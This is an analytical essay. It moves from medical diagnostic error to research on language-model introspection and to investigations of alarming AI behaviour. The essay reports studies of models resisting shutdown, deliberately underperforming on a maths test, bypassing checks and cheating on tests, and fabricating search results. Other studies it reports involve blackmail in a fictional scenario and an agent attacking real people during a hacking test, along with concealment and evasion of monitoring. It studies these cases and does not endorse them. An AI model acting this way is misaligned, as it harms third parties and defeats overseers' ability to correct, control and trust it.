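Doctors use differential diagnosis to avoid settling on the wrong cause. They list the conditions that could account for the symptoms and use questions, examinations and tests to choose between them. For chest pain, the list might include acid reflux, a pulmonary embolism and a heart attack. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before gathering or considering enough evidence. Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards. Anchoring on a referral note, for example, can lead to premature closure, but a doctor can also settle on a diagnosis too early without one.

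*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with bloody blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and gave antibiotics. They also suspected a pulmonary embolism, which they couldn't rule out because an allergy prevented the usual scan. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they attributed the drop to the suspected embolism. The patient actually had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue beneath the skin, and needed emergency surgery the next morning.

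*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) looked for anchoring in 108,019 emergency visits by American veterans with heart failure who had come in short of breath. In 4.1% of visits, the reason recorded before the doctor saw the patient mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors tested 8.8% of this group for a pulmonary embolism, compared with 13.4% of the rest. When doctors did test these patients, they took about 15 minutes longer.

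Every patient had heart failure, but it was unclear whether it had caused that day's breathlessness, as in Benzi's example of the swollen legs. Embolism was about equally common in the two groups over the next 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%), which suggests that the note was a poor reason to test less.

Ly and colleagues also report that doctors diagnosed fewer embolisms during the visit when the note mentioned heart failure. That result rests on only about two diagnosed patients in that group, an unadjusted rate of 0.05% across about 4,400 visits. The difference in testing is much firmer, but anchoring may not explain all of it. Patients who mentioned heart failure to the nurse may have described their symptoms to the doctor in the same way, and the records leave out some things that doctors can see. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments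 would be useful.

Marx and colleagues provide one of the better estimates of how often diagnosis goes wrong, because they reviewed randomly ordered records instead of starting from known mistakes. They found errors in 52 of 347 patients on general medical wards in five Swiss hospitals, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%), and 43 of the 52 came to some harm. Doctors had missed the correct diagnosis or considered it late in 40 of the 52 cases, and had given too much weight to another diagnosis in 26. However, diagnostic errors are hard to judge from records. The two reviewers initially disagreed about 48 patients, 32 of whom ended up among the errors.

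Diagnostic error rates reported elsewhere vary with the patients and the definition of error. *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* cites an American estimate that about 5% of adult outpatients experience a diagnostic error each year. For sepsis alone, the review *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* found published rates from 0.57% to 86.2%, depending on what counted as an error.

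None of these figures is a rate of premature closure. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which analysed 100 known errors, is the study usually cited to show that premature closure matters. According to a summary in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, faulty thinking contributed to about three-quarters of those errors, and premature closure was its most common form. But because the study included only errors, it can't show how often doctors stopped early and were right.

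Longer lists of possibilities don't always lead to better diagnoses. Marx and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which computer-generated lists for emergency patients did not improve diagnostic quality. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* offers more support for revisiting a first impression, though it notes that further analysis doesn't always help.

### "Cause unknown" as a result

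The American National Academy of Medicine defines diagnostic error as failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation" of a patient's health problem, or to communicate it. Read literally, this would make every unexplained illness an error. Marx and colleagues more fairly ask whether the doctors missed an opportunity to reach a correct and timely diagnosis. If the doctors did the appropriate tests and the results don't favour any cause, "cause unknown" is the accurate conclusion.

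Such a result can still be informative. "Non-cardiac chest pain" can refer to a problem with the gullet, the lining of the lungs or the chest muscles, without specifying which. Maung points out that the diagnosis is still valuable because it excludes the heart. The patient doesn't need treatment for a heart attack, and the doctor can investigate the other causes. An exclusion is more useful when it rules out more of the possible causes. Ruling out tuberculosis, for example, still leaves many possible causes of a chronic cough.

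It also matters whether the cause is unknown only to the doctor or to medicine as a whole. If a patient has unexplained joint pain, another blood test may show which of several well-understood diseases is responsible. Medicine doesn't yet understand what causes depression, and no available test can identify the cause in a particular patient, who may do better to start treatment than to wait for an explanation.

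Doctors don't need to claim a cause before they treat a patient. The doctors of the patient with the swollen leg reasonably gave blood thinners because they couldn't exclude an embolism, but this gave them no evidence that an embolism was making the blood pressure fall. If they had recorded the cause of the falling blood pressure as unknown, they would have had a reason to look at the leg again that night.

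## Language models that notice a disturbance and misname it

Some language models can tell that researchers have disturbed their activations but misidentify the disturbance when asked about it. Because the researchers caused the disturbance, they can check separately whether the model detected it and whether it identified it correctly.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection on Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the method alters the activations at one of them:

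1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at the chosen layer, just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The resulting list of numbers, or vector, represents bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Add the vector to the activations from just before this question until the end of the reply.

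The addition, known as steering, is simple:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activations, v is the vector and α sets its strength. The model reads the same text with or without the vector.

The answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought about bread" implies that the model's state is unusual (detection), that the disturbance is about bread (classification), and that someone injected it (causal diagnosis). The first claim can be true even when the model has no good basis for the other two.

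At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. To succeed, it had to answer coherently, say it detected an injected concept before mentioning the concept, and name it correctly. The order mattered because the model might otherwise have inferred the injection from its own writing about, for example, bread. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. The study did not train the models for the task, unlike studies that train models to predict their own behaviour.

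Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. The vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer is no, as would be expected if they simply made the model say yes. The vector might also have made the model more likely to talk about bread, with "yes" as the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

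Other results already suggested that detection and naming might be separate. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 of 100. It noticed reversed concept vectors about as often as ordinary ones. In both cases the names it gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspected that the model had made them up.

### Apples

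In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They report no false alarms in the unsteered controls (0 of 30 and 0 of 50), though samples this small can't rule out underlying false-alarm rates of nearly 10% and 6%. Still, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, so at the better layers its yes answers clearly depended on the steering.

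Only 1.3% to 13.9% of the concepts were named correctly, even though the language model that graded the answers accepted related words, such as "weather" for lightning. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong name, at 21.3%.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if a model had some access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses would be related to it, but the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. The marking partly guarantees this result because it counted near misses as correct, which left them out of the wrong guesses. Still, there can't have been many near misses, since correct names never exceeded 13.9%.

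The preference for apples remains unexplained. Without steering, Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word, so it might be a default guess, but Llama gives it only 0.01%.

Three further experiments tested whether naming could change while detection stayed the same:

- **Priming.** The standard prompt includes a scripted reply from the model, "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced it with the injected concept, such as "Blood." This helped the models name the concept but did not help them detect the injection.
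- **Stopped steering.** They steered Qwen while it read the prompt and stopped before it replied. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Steering during the reply had apparently been supplying many of the correct names.
- **Timing.** Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies. Correct names took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. Qwen usually committed itself to yes or no before it gave any name.

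These results suggest that naming depends on something that detection does not need. They don't fully establish two mechanisms, because naming may just be a harder task for the same mechanism. Someone who hears a faint voice through a wall, for example, can tell that a person is speaking without making out the words, though both tasks rely on the same hearing. A change that damaged detection but largely spared naming would be stronger evidence for two mechanisms.

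### What a "yes" is evidence of

Lederman and Mahowald also showed their models a transcript in which another, fictional model said only "Ok," and asked whether anyone had injected a thought into that model. The transcript gave no indication either way, and unsteered models never reported an injection. Steered models often did, and at many layers they reported one in the fictional model about as often as in themselves.

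At some early layers, Qwen's detection rate was up to 51 percentage points higher when the question was about Qwen itself than when it was about another model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its internal state, but they have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about the other model was longer, and when they wrote similarly long prompts about Qwen, detection at early layers was also low. A short prompt about another model produced far more yes answers than the long one, though often still fewer than the short prompt about Qwen.

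Steering also led models to affirm experiences they could not have had, such as seeing images or feeling their hands, though less readily than they affirmed having injected thoughts. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 12% to 16% of trials with steering at layer 30 and never without steering. Steering had almost no effect on most ordinary factual questions, so it did not create a general tendency to say yes. One exception was a question about whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, which the steered model affirmed 22.7% of the time.

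A smaller model did have a general bias toward answering yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injections into Llama 3.1 8B made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount for the detection question as for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater (r = 0.999). The model's yes answers were therefore no evidence that it had noticed anything. Yet when the researchers altered one of ten sentences and asked which one, the same model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, so it had an ability that its yes-or-no answers did not show.

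Even when a model does detect a disturbance, that may not support its claim about the cause. In the original experiment, the model's state was unusual only when someone had injected a vector, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would appear to detect injections. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated these two abilities by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

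Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. At first the models could answer only "injection" or "no intervention", so neither answer was quite right. But when Singh and colleagues added "textual manipulation" as an option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. A yes from either model is therefore only weak evidence of an injection rather than some other irregularity. The researchers don't conclude that the models are incapable of introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish injections from textual manipulation.

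### Detection and naming inside the network

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the network responsible for detecting and naming an injected concept, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. To measure naming separately, they wrote the beginning of the reply, including the "yes", and let the model fill in the concept. Detection was most common when they injected the concept vector in the middle of the model's 62 layers, while naming improved towards the last layers. This is plausible because a vector for bread injected near the output can lead almost directly to the word "bread", while answering yes takes more processing.

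Macar and colleagues traced detection to two sets of features, which are components of the model's activations. "Gate" features make the model answer no by default. A very large number of weaker "evidence carriers" respond to injections and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer yes. When the researchers reset the main gates to the values they would have had without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

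This result tests the faint-voice explanation, because if the model had one weak signal for both tasks, naming should have suffered at least as much as detection. Detection and naming aren't fully separate, since they were positively correlated for injections in the middle-to-late layers. The gates may also control how readily the model answers yes more than whether it detects a disturbance. Removing a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. About four in ten yes answers included the right name both before and after the removal, so the model reported disturbances more often without naming them more accurately.

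Locating a disturbance also seems to be partly separate from detecting it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a vector at one of ten positions in a text and asked three smaller models to name the position or answer "none". They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions. One group of heads affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which. When the researchers combined the first group's output from an injection at one position with the later heads' output from an injection at a second position, the models usually reported the second position.

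### Evidence that some models do better

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model can both detect and name a disturbance. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier exchange, and stopped before asking it about the steering. After steering, the probability of "yes" was 0.3%, but it rose to 39.9% when the prompt explained how a model might detect steering. Without steering, the same explanation raised it only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

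They also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine, and read its choice from a layer near the output. With the best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. This is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to three. The model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (r = 0.68 across 24 prompts), which suggests a shared ability, but two larger models showed no significant correlation.

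Lederman and Mahowald object that traces of a concept can persist in the activations and affect later answers without the model recognising them as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation, and their data support it, because the model's choices carried the most information about the concept under a prompt where detection was no better than chance.

A different test gives clearer evidence of naming, at least for one model. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, injected concepts into six models that process both images and text, while showing them a plain grey picture. A correct answer had to name the concept as a thought without also reporting it as visible in the picture. Two of the models said yes to fewer than 9% of injections. The results for the other four were:

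| Model | Said yes | Said yes and named it correctly | Correct names per 100 yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 10.0% | 36 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 6.7% | 22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 4.7% | 8 |

Under the same injection, Gemma gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. Its success therefore doesn't seem to come merely from the injection steering it to talk about the concept. This is evidence against the claim that language models in general fail to identify injected content.

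Gemma was much worse at keeping track of where a concept came from. At twice the injection strength, it reported the concept as visible in the grey picture in 51% of trials. When the picture showed a different object, its rate of correct answers fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it claimed to detect an injected thought for 93% of pictures, and offered associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

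### Information that a model carries but does not report

A model can answer wrongly even when its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 3 32B's own answers with those of a linear probe trained on its activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and tested whether the model and the probe could identify which one, at several stages of the model's training. Early on, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of the base model's training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

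The second result may not require much self-knowledge. A probe could identify the sentence 37.2% of the time before the model had received any training, so the network's structure alone carries some of the information forward. The model's score also depended heavily on the layer, falling to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0. They conclude that a model could locate such a disturbance without any general ability to inspect its own computation or explain its reasoning.

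Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings with an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. On their reading, people can sense that something unusual has happened in their thinking, but afterwards make up an account of what it was. The comparison fits Qwen's "apple" answers better than it fits Gemma, which often gave the right name. A correct report that something is wrong doesn't show an overseer that the explanation following it is right. Qwen3-VL-8B gave no false alarms in 151 trials without an injection, but when it correctly detected an injection, it failed to name the right concept more than nine times in ten.

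## From an AI agent's flagged action to the reason for it

When a monitor flags something an AI agent did, the right response depends on why the agent did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses a case similar to the deleted logging script. If the agent was confused and only wanted to save time, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. Asking the agent won't settle why it acted, since a model can correctly notice a disturbance and still misname it. Investigators have instead turned to experiments, the most disputed of which concern models that resist being switched off.

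### Shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen language models a simple task and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that, over more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even with an explicit instruction not to. The wording and position of that instruction made a large difference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials at first. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

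The logs can confirm the observation that a model interfered with the shutdown. "Shutdown resistance" is a category, and it fits if it means only that the model bypassed the shutdown and kept working. This behaviour was not unusual for o3, GPT-5 or Grok 4 in this test, because they rarely complied. "Self-preservation" is a causal claim, because it implies that the model acted to continue existing. A resistance rate of 95% supports that claim no better than a rate of 5%.

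Google DeepMind researchers tested the causal claim by changing what they told the model. They used a similar set of maths problems, with a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, because it counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these results over 1,000 runs per condition:

| Condition | Complied at once |
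|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Under the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and none in 500 with up to about 0.6%.

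These results count heavily against a strong survival drive. Such a drive should have caused resistance when the researchers told the model about its replacement, and when the shutdown came after the task, since that shutdown would have been just as final. The results don't distinguish between the remaining explanations. A model would comply in all three conditions if it had a drive to finish its task, or a weak survival drive, that clear instructions override, or if it had taken the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. Gemini's chain of thought gives some support to the puzzle explanation. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite an instruction to allow shutdown, its chain of thought included speculation about whether the notice was part of the real challenge.

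The successful prompt also changed two things at once. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept the shutdown, so they told it what to do as well as what took priority. Some of the failures at 84% were therefore attempts to obey, and the rise to 100% doesn't measure the effect of stating the priority alone.

### Whether the explanation is reassuring

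Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that they too thought the models resisted shutdown mainly to complete the task. They added that the DeepMind wording had not removed resistance in every model they tried. Thorstad's figures are consistent with this. When Palisade told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the model still resisted in 2% of trials. The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, so "the behaviour vanished" is true only of three other models.

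Palisade also pointed out that there are so many possible prompts that someone who searches them can find one that removes almost any particular behaviour. Finding such a prompt therefore shows that the behaviour depends on the instructions, but not how the behaviour would change in a different situation.

Other critics objected that resistance for the sake of a task is what people had feared. The argument from instrumental convergence, which Thorstad traces to Nick Bostrom and others, is that self-preservation helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue it. A model needs only a task and the recognition that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. On this view, the DeepMind experiment showed that the models prioritized explicit instructions over finishing the task, but it didn't show that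 they had misunderstood.

In the discussion that followed, a DeepMind researcher distinguished a goal that a model takes from its instructions from one that it carries between sessions. An operator can override the first kind by adding a rule. The critic answered that a model which concludes afresh in each session that shutdown is unhelpful would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting wish to survive. They disagree mainly about how well operators can control a model's goals through instructions. The experiment shows such control over one action that the instructions named, but not that a general rule would cover the many other actions that might help with a task. The DeepMind researcher accepted that a bare instruction to obey the user's intent would probably have failed here, because the model didn't know what the user intended.

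Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's results that future systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm, the results came from a single study of a single task, the most persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed the behaviour in DeepMind's tests. The second reason is now somewhat weaker, because Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the collection of tasks. These failures were mostly milder than those in Palisade's study, since the models usually just kept working.

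Biyani and colleagues had given the models a way to check whether a request came from the operator. In smaller runs without it, failures on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Doubt about who sent the request may explain much of the increase, but these runs also lacked the protocol's explicit instructions about how to respond, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. Such doubt can be useful. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26.

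The label covers different behaviors. In 18.5% of the failures on recorded developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing the shutdown. In others, the model said that the task came first, even after confirming that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues caution that these stated reasons do not establish the model's motive.

### Mistakes and misalignment

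*If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes two explanations of a harmful action. The action is a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and did so anyway. Misalignment in this sense doesn't require a survival motive, so Grok 4's action would count if it understood that it should let itself be shut down but carried on for the sake of a maths problem. Gemini made a mistake if it honestly took the notice for a puzzle.

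Other writers use "misalignment" more broadly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that some definitions cover any unauthorised or deceptive behaviour, while others cover any harmful outcome. It warns that if a bad outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, the term becomes a "catch-all explanation for failure" that nobody can test. Defining misalignment by what the system knew avoids this problem, but investigators then have to establish what it knew.

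A model's answer to that question can depend on the wording. Researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a number-guessing task with unreliable hints. In 76.8% of runs, it looked up the answer in a file instead. When the researchers later asked about its own conduct, it called this legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when they asked about the same conduct in the third person. The model could evidently recognise the conduct as cheating, but that doesn't prove that it did so during the task. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a related result from simple grid worlds, where some failures seemed to come from how agents turned information into action rather than from missing information.

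### The method of model forensics

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. *Model Incrimination*, whose title uses an earlier name for the practice, tests methods in six environments. Investigators first read the chain of thought to collect possible explanations. They then change the prompt or the environment so that the explanations predict different behaviour, and run the model many times. They cannot look up the true reason afterwards, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

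The chain of thought is a source of hypotheses here, so it has to be readable but not completely faithful. If it were unreadable, an investigator with only yes-or-no answers about the model's behaviour wouldn't know what to ask. The incident also has to be repeatable, which requires at least a saved copy of the conversation and the state of the files. Even this may not be enough if the agent used live websites.

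Editing a prompt to remove a suspected cause of a model's behaviour may remove only part of it. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test in 60.5% of runs after reading that its developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, and would train the skill out of it. Its reasoning suggested that it often took this warning as a hint about what the user wanted. Researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, often because it gave the warning more weight than the new sentence. When they made it clearer that the warning wasn't an instruction, but kept the threat, the rate fell to 4.2%. If they had stopped after the first change, they might have concluded that misreading the warning explained less than half of the behaviour.

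### Why Kimi K2.5 disclosed a client's surveillance work

Researchers using this approach asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to surveil ethnic minorities. Kimi disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. It never did so when the researchers replaced the review with harmless content, so something in the review caused the disclosures.

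To find out what led the agent to disclose, the researchers removed one factor at a time. Replacing the ethically troubling content by having the client track vehicles instead of people reduced disclosure to 35%. Changes that addressed legal concerns or the risk to investors each lowered the rate by only about 10 percentage points. Removing several factors together lowered it to about 3%.

Changing only one factor could miss a real cause, such as the company's country, when stronger causes hid its effect. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first reduced disclosure only from 65% to 59%, which was not statistically significant. After the researchers removed the other main factors, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same move reduced disclosure from 19% to 3%.

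Ethical objections don't fully explain the disclosures either. With the review unchanged, Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to its landlords. The researchers concluded that Kimi was partly protecting readers who had money at stake. This fits the gap between the board and the landlords, although disclosure to investors fell only to 54% when they were told that they faced no financial risk.

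Kimi's own explanations would have been a poor guide to the size of these effects. When the researchers required it to justify its edits, its justifications included protecting investors in every run where it disclosed, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Ethics had the largest measured effect of the three, though it appeared least often. But when the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives, it put human rights first, which agrees with the experiments.

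### Why Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts

In the second investigation, the researchers told Kimi K2 Thinking to set up an automatic check for a certain kind of error in a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the save. Kimi was supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its chain of thought included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

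If Kimi took the shortcut out of laziness, meaning a tendency to choose the option with less effort, it should have done so less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The shortcut rate did fall steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If Kimi had instead believed that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes have said so when the researchers described the situation in the third person, but it never did. Both results support laziness as the reason, but neither shows whether Kimi knew, when it took the shortcut, that the user would disapprove.

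To test for that knowledge, the researchers checked whether Kimi would try to conceal its shortcuts. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss a shortcut, and a broad one, which would expose it. If Kimi had something to hide, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after honest work, but it did not.

How much this null result means depends on how often the test would detect a model that knew it was breaking the rules. Suppose we start out 50% confident that Kimi knew, and that a model that didn't know would never show the pattern. If the test detects 80% of models that know, a null result lowers our estimate to 17%. If it detects only 10%, the estimate falls only to 47%. Nobody knows this test's actual detection rate. Kimi might have suspected an evaluation, misunderstood the choice of review, or known that it was breaking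 the rules and still been unwilling to hide it. The researchers therefore report no substantial evidence of misalignment and say that they could easily be wrong. Trying the test on a model already known to hide its misconduct would help show how sensitive it is.

A newer model from the same company shows that the last possibility is realistic. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks containing a contradictory test, and counted altering the solution just to pass that test as cheating. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 episodes, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 and never explained the conflict. A search for concealment would find none in most of Kimi K3's cheating episodes, even though the model had plainly noticed the problem.

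### Ten benign explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which closer study found a benign explanation for alarming behaviour. The shutdown experiment and R1's poor maths scores are two of them. Three others are:

- **Invented search results.** Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic. Anthropic found that the model took the claims for a prompt injection, which is an attempt to manipulate a model through text that it reads, and that its training had taught it to ignore these.
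- **Blackmail.** Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86% of runs of a fictional scenario. The rate fell to 18% without a line in the prompt asking it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.
- **Copied answers.** Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to write a prompt that would improve another model's maths, but it often put the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

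The evidence in these cases varies in strength. A rate of 18% leaves much of the blackmail unexplained, although Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail. The post attributes Kimi's copying to poor judgement, but having to write about the risk would also deter a model that knew it was cheating and expected someone to read the note.

The list can't show how often alarming behaviour is benign. The post says its cases were chosen to emphasize that benign explanations are common, and it doesn't report how many investigations ended otherwise. Three of the ten cases come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and two from Google DeepMind researchers who worked mainly with Google's. A benign cause may also be easier to establish, because one clarified instruction can make the behaviour disappear, while a hidden motive may take many experiments to demonstrate.

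Some of the explanations are benign only in a loose sense. In one case on the list, Claude Mythos Preview's drive to complete its users' tasks outweighed its concern about the risk, so it used methods they would not have endorsed. If the model knew the users would object, this is misalignment by the post's own definition. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that misalignment in current models is real and comes mainly from training that rewards the wrong things on tasks whose results are hard to check. That explanation is about training, so it and an account of what the model was trying to do in a particular run can both be true.

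### When the benign explanation failed

In July 2026, during a hacking skills test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It had called them "personas" in its reasoning, so the obvious benign explanation was that it thought they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

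During long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the main target was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether attacking was allowed.

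After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. If it had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the target was real, the attacks should have become rarer as its answers changed. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

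Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its goal of finishing the task biased how it interpreted the evidence. For example, it often inferred that the target was an AI agent because the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. The target was real, so faulty arguments would tend to favour that conclusion even without bias. Stronger evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

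The case doesn't fit either definition neatly. Mythos 5 could say that the attack would hurt someone, but during the attack, it often said that the target was simulated or didn't consider the harm at all. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on what the models wrote, that the follow-up runs were simulated, and that they have only indirect evidence for the role of training.

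In 100 new scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models tested ranged from 0% to 8%. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model usually said that the environment was fake. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the improvement may not carry over to real work.

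### Whether there is a motive to find

All of these investigations assume that a model has reasons for its actions that are stable enough to discover. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses an objection that it credits mostly to Jack Lindsey, who ran the concept-injection experiments. A model may hold a belief at one point in a text and not at another. One part of the network may drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. The assistant that users talk to may also be unaware of some influences on what the underlying model writes, so a single act of blackmail might be weak evidence of the assistant's character.

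In reply, the post defines motives modestly, as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. On this definition, "Kimi is lazy" is a prediction that Kimi will take more shortcuts when honest work takes more effort, in this task and others, whether or not it feels reluctant. This makes claims about motives testable, but it doesn't guarantee that every behaviour has a motive in this sense.

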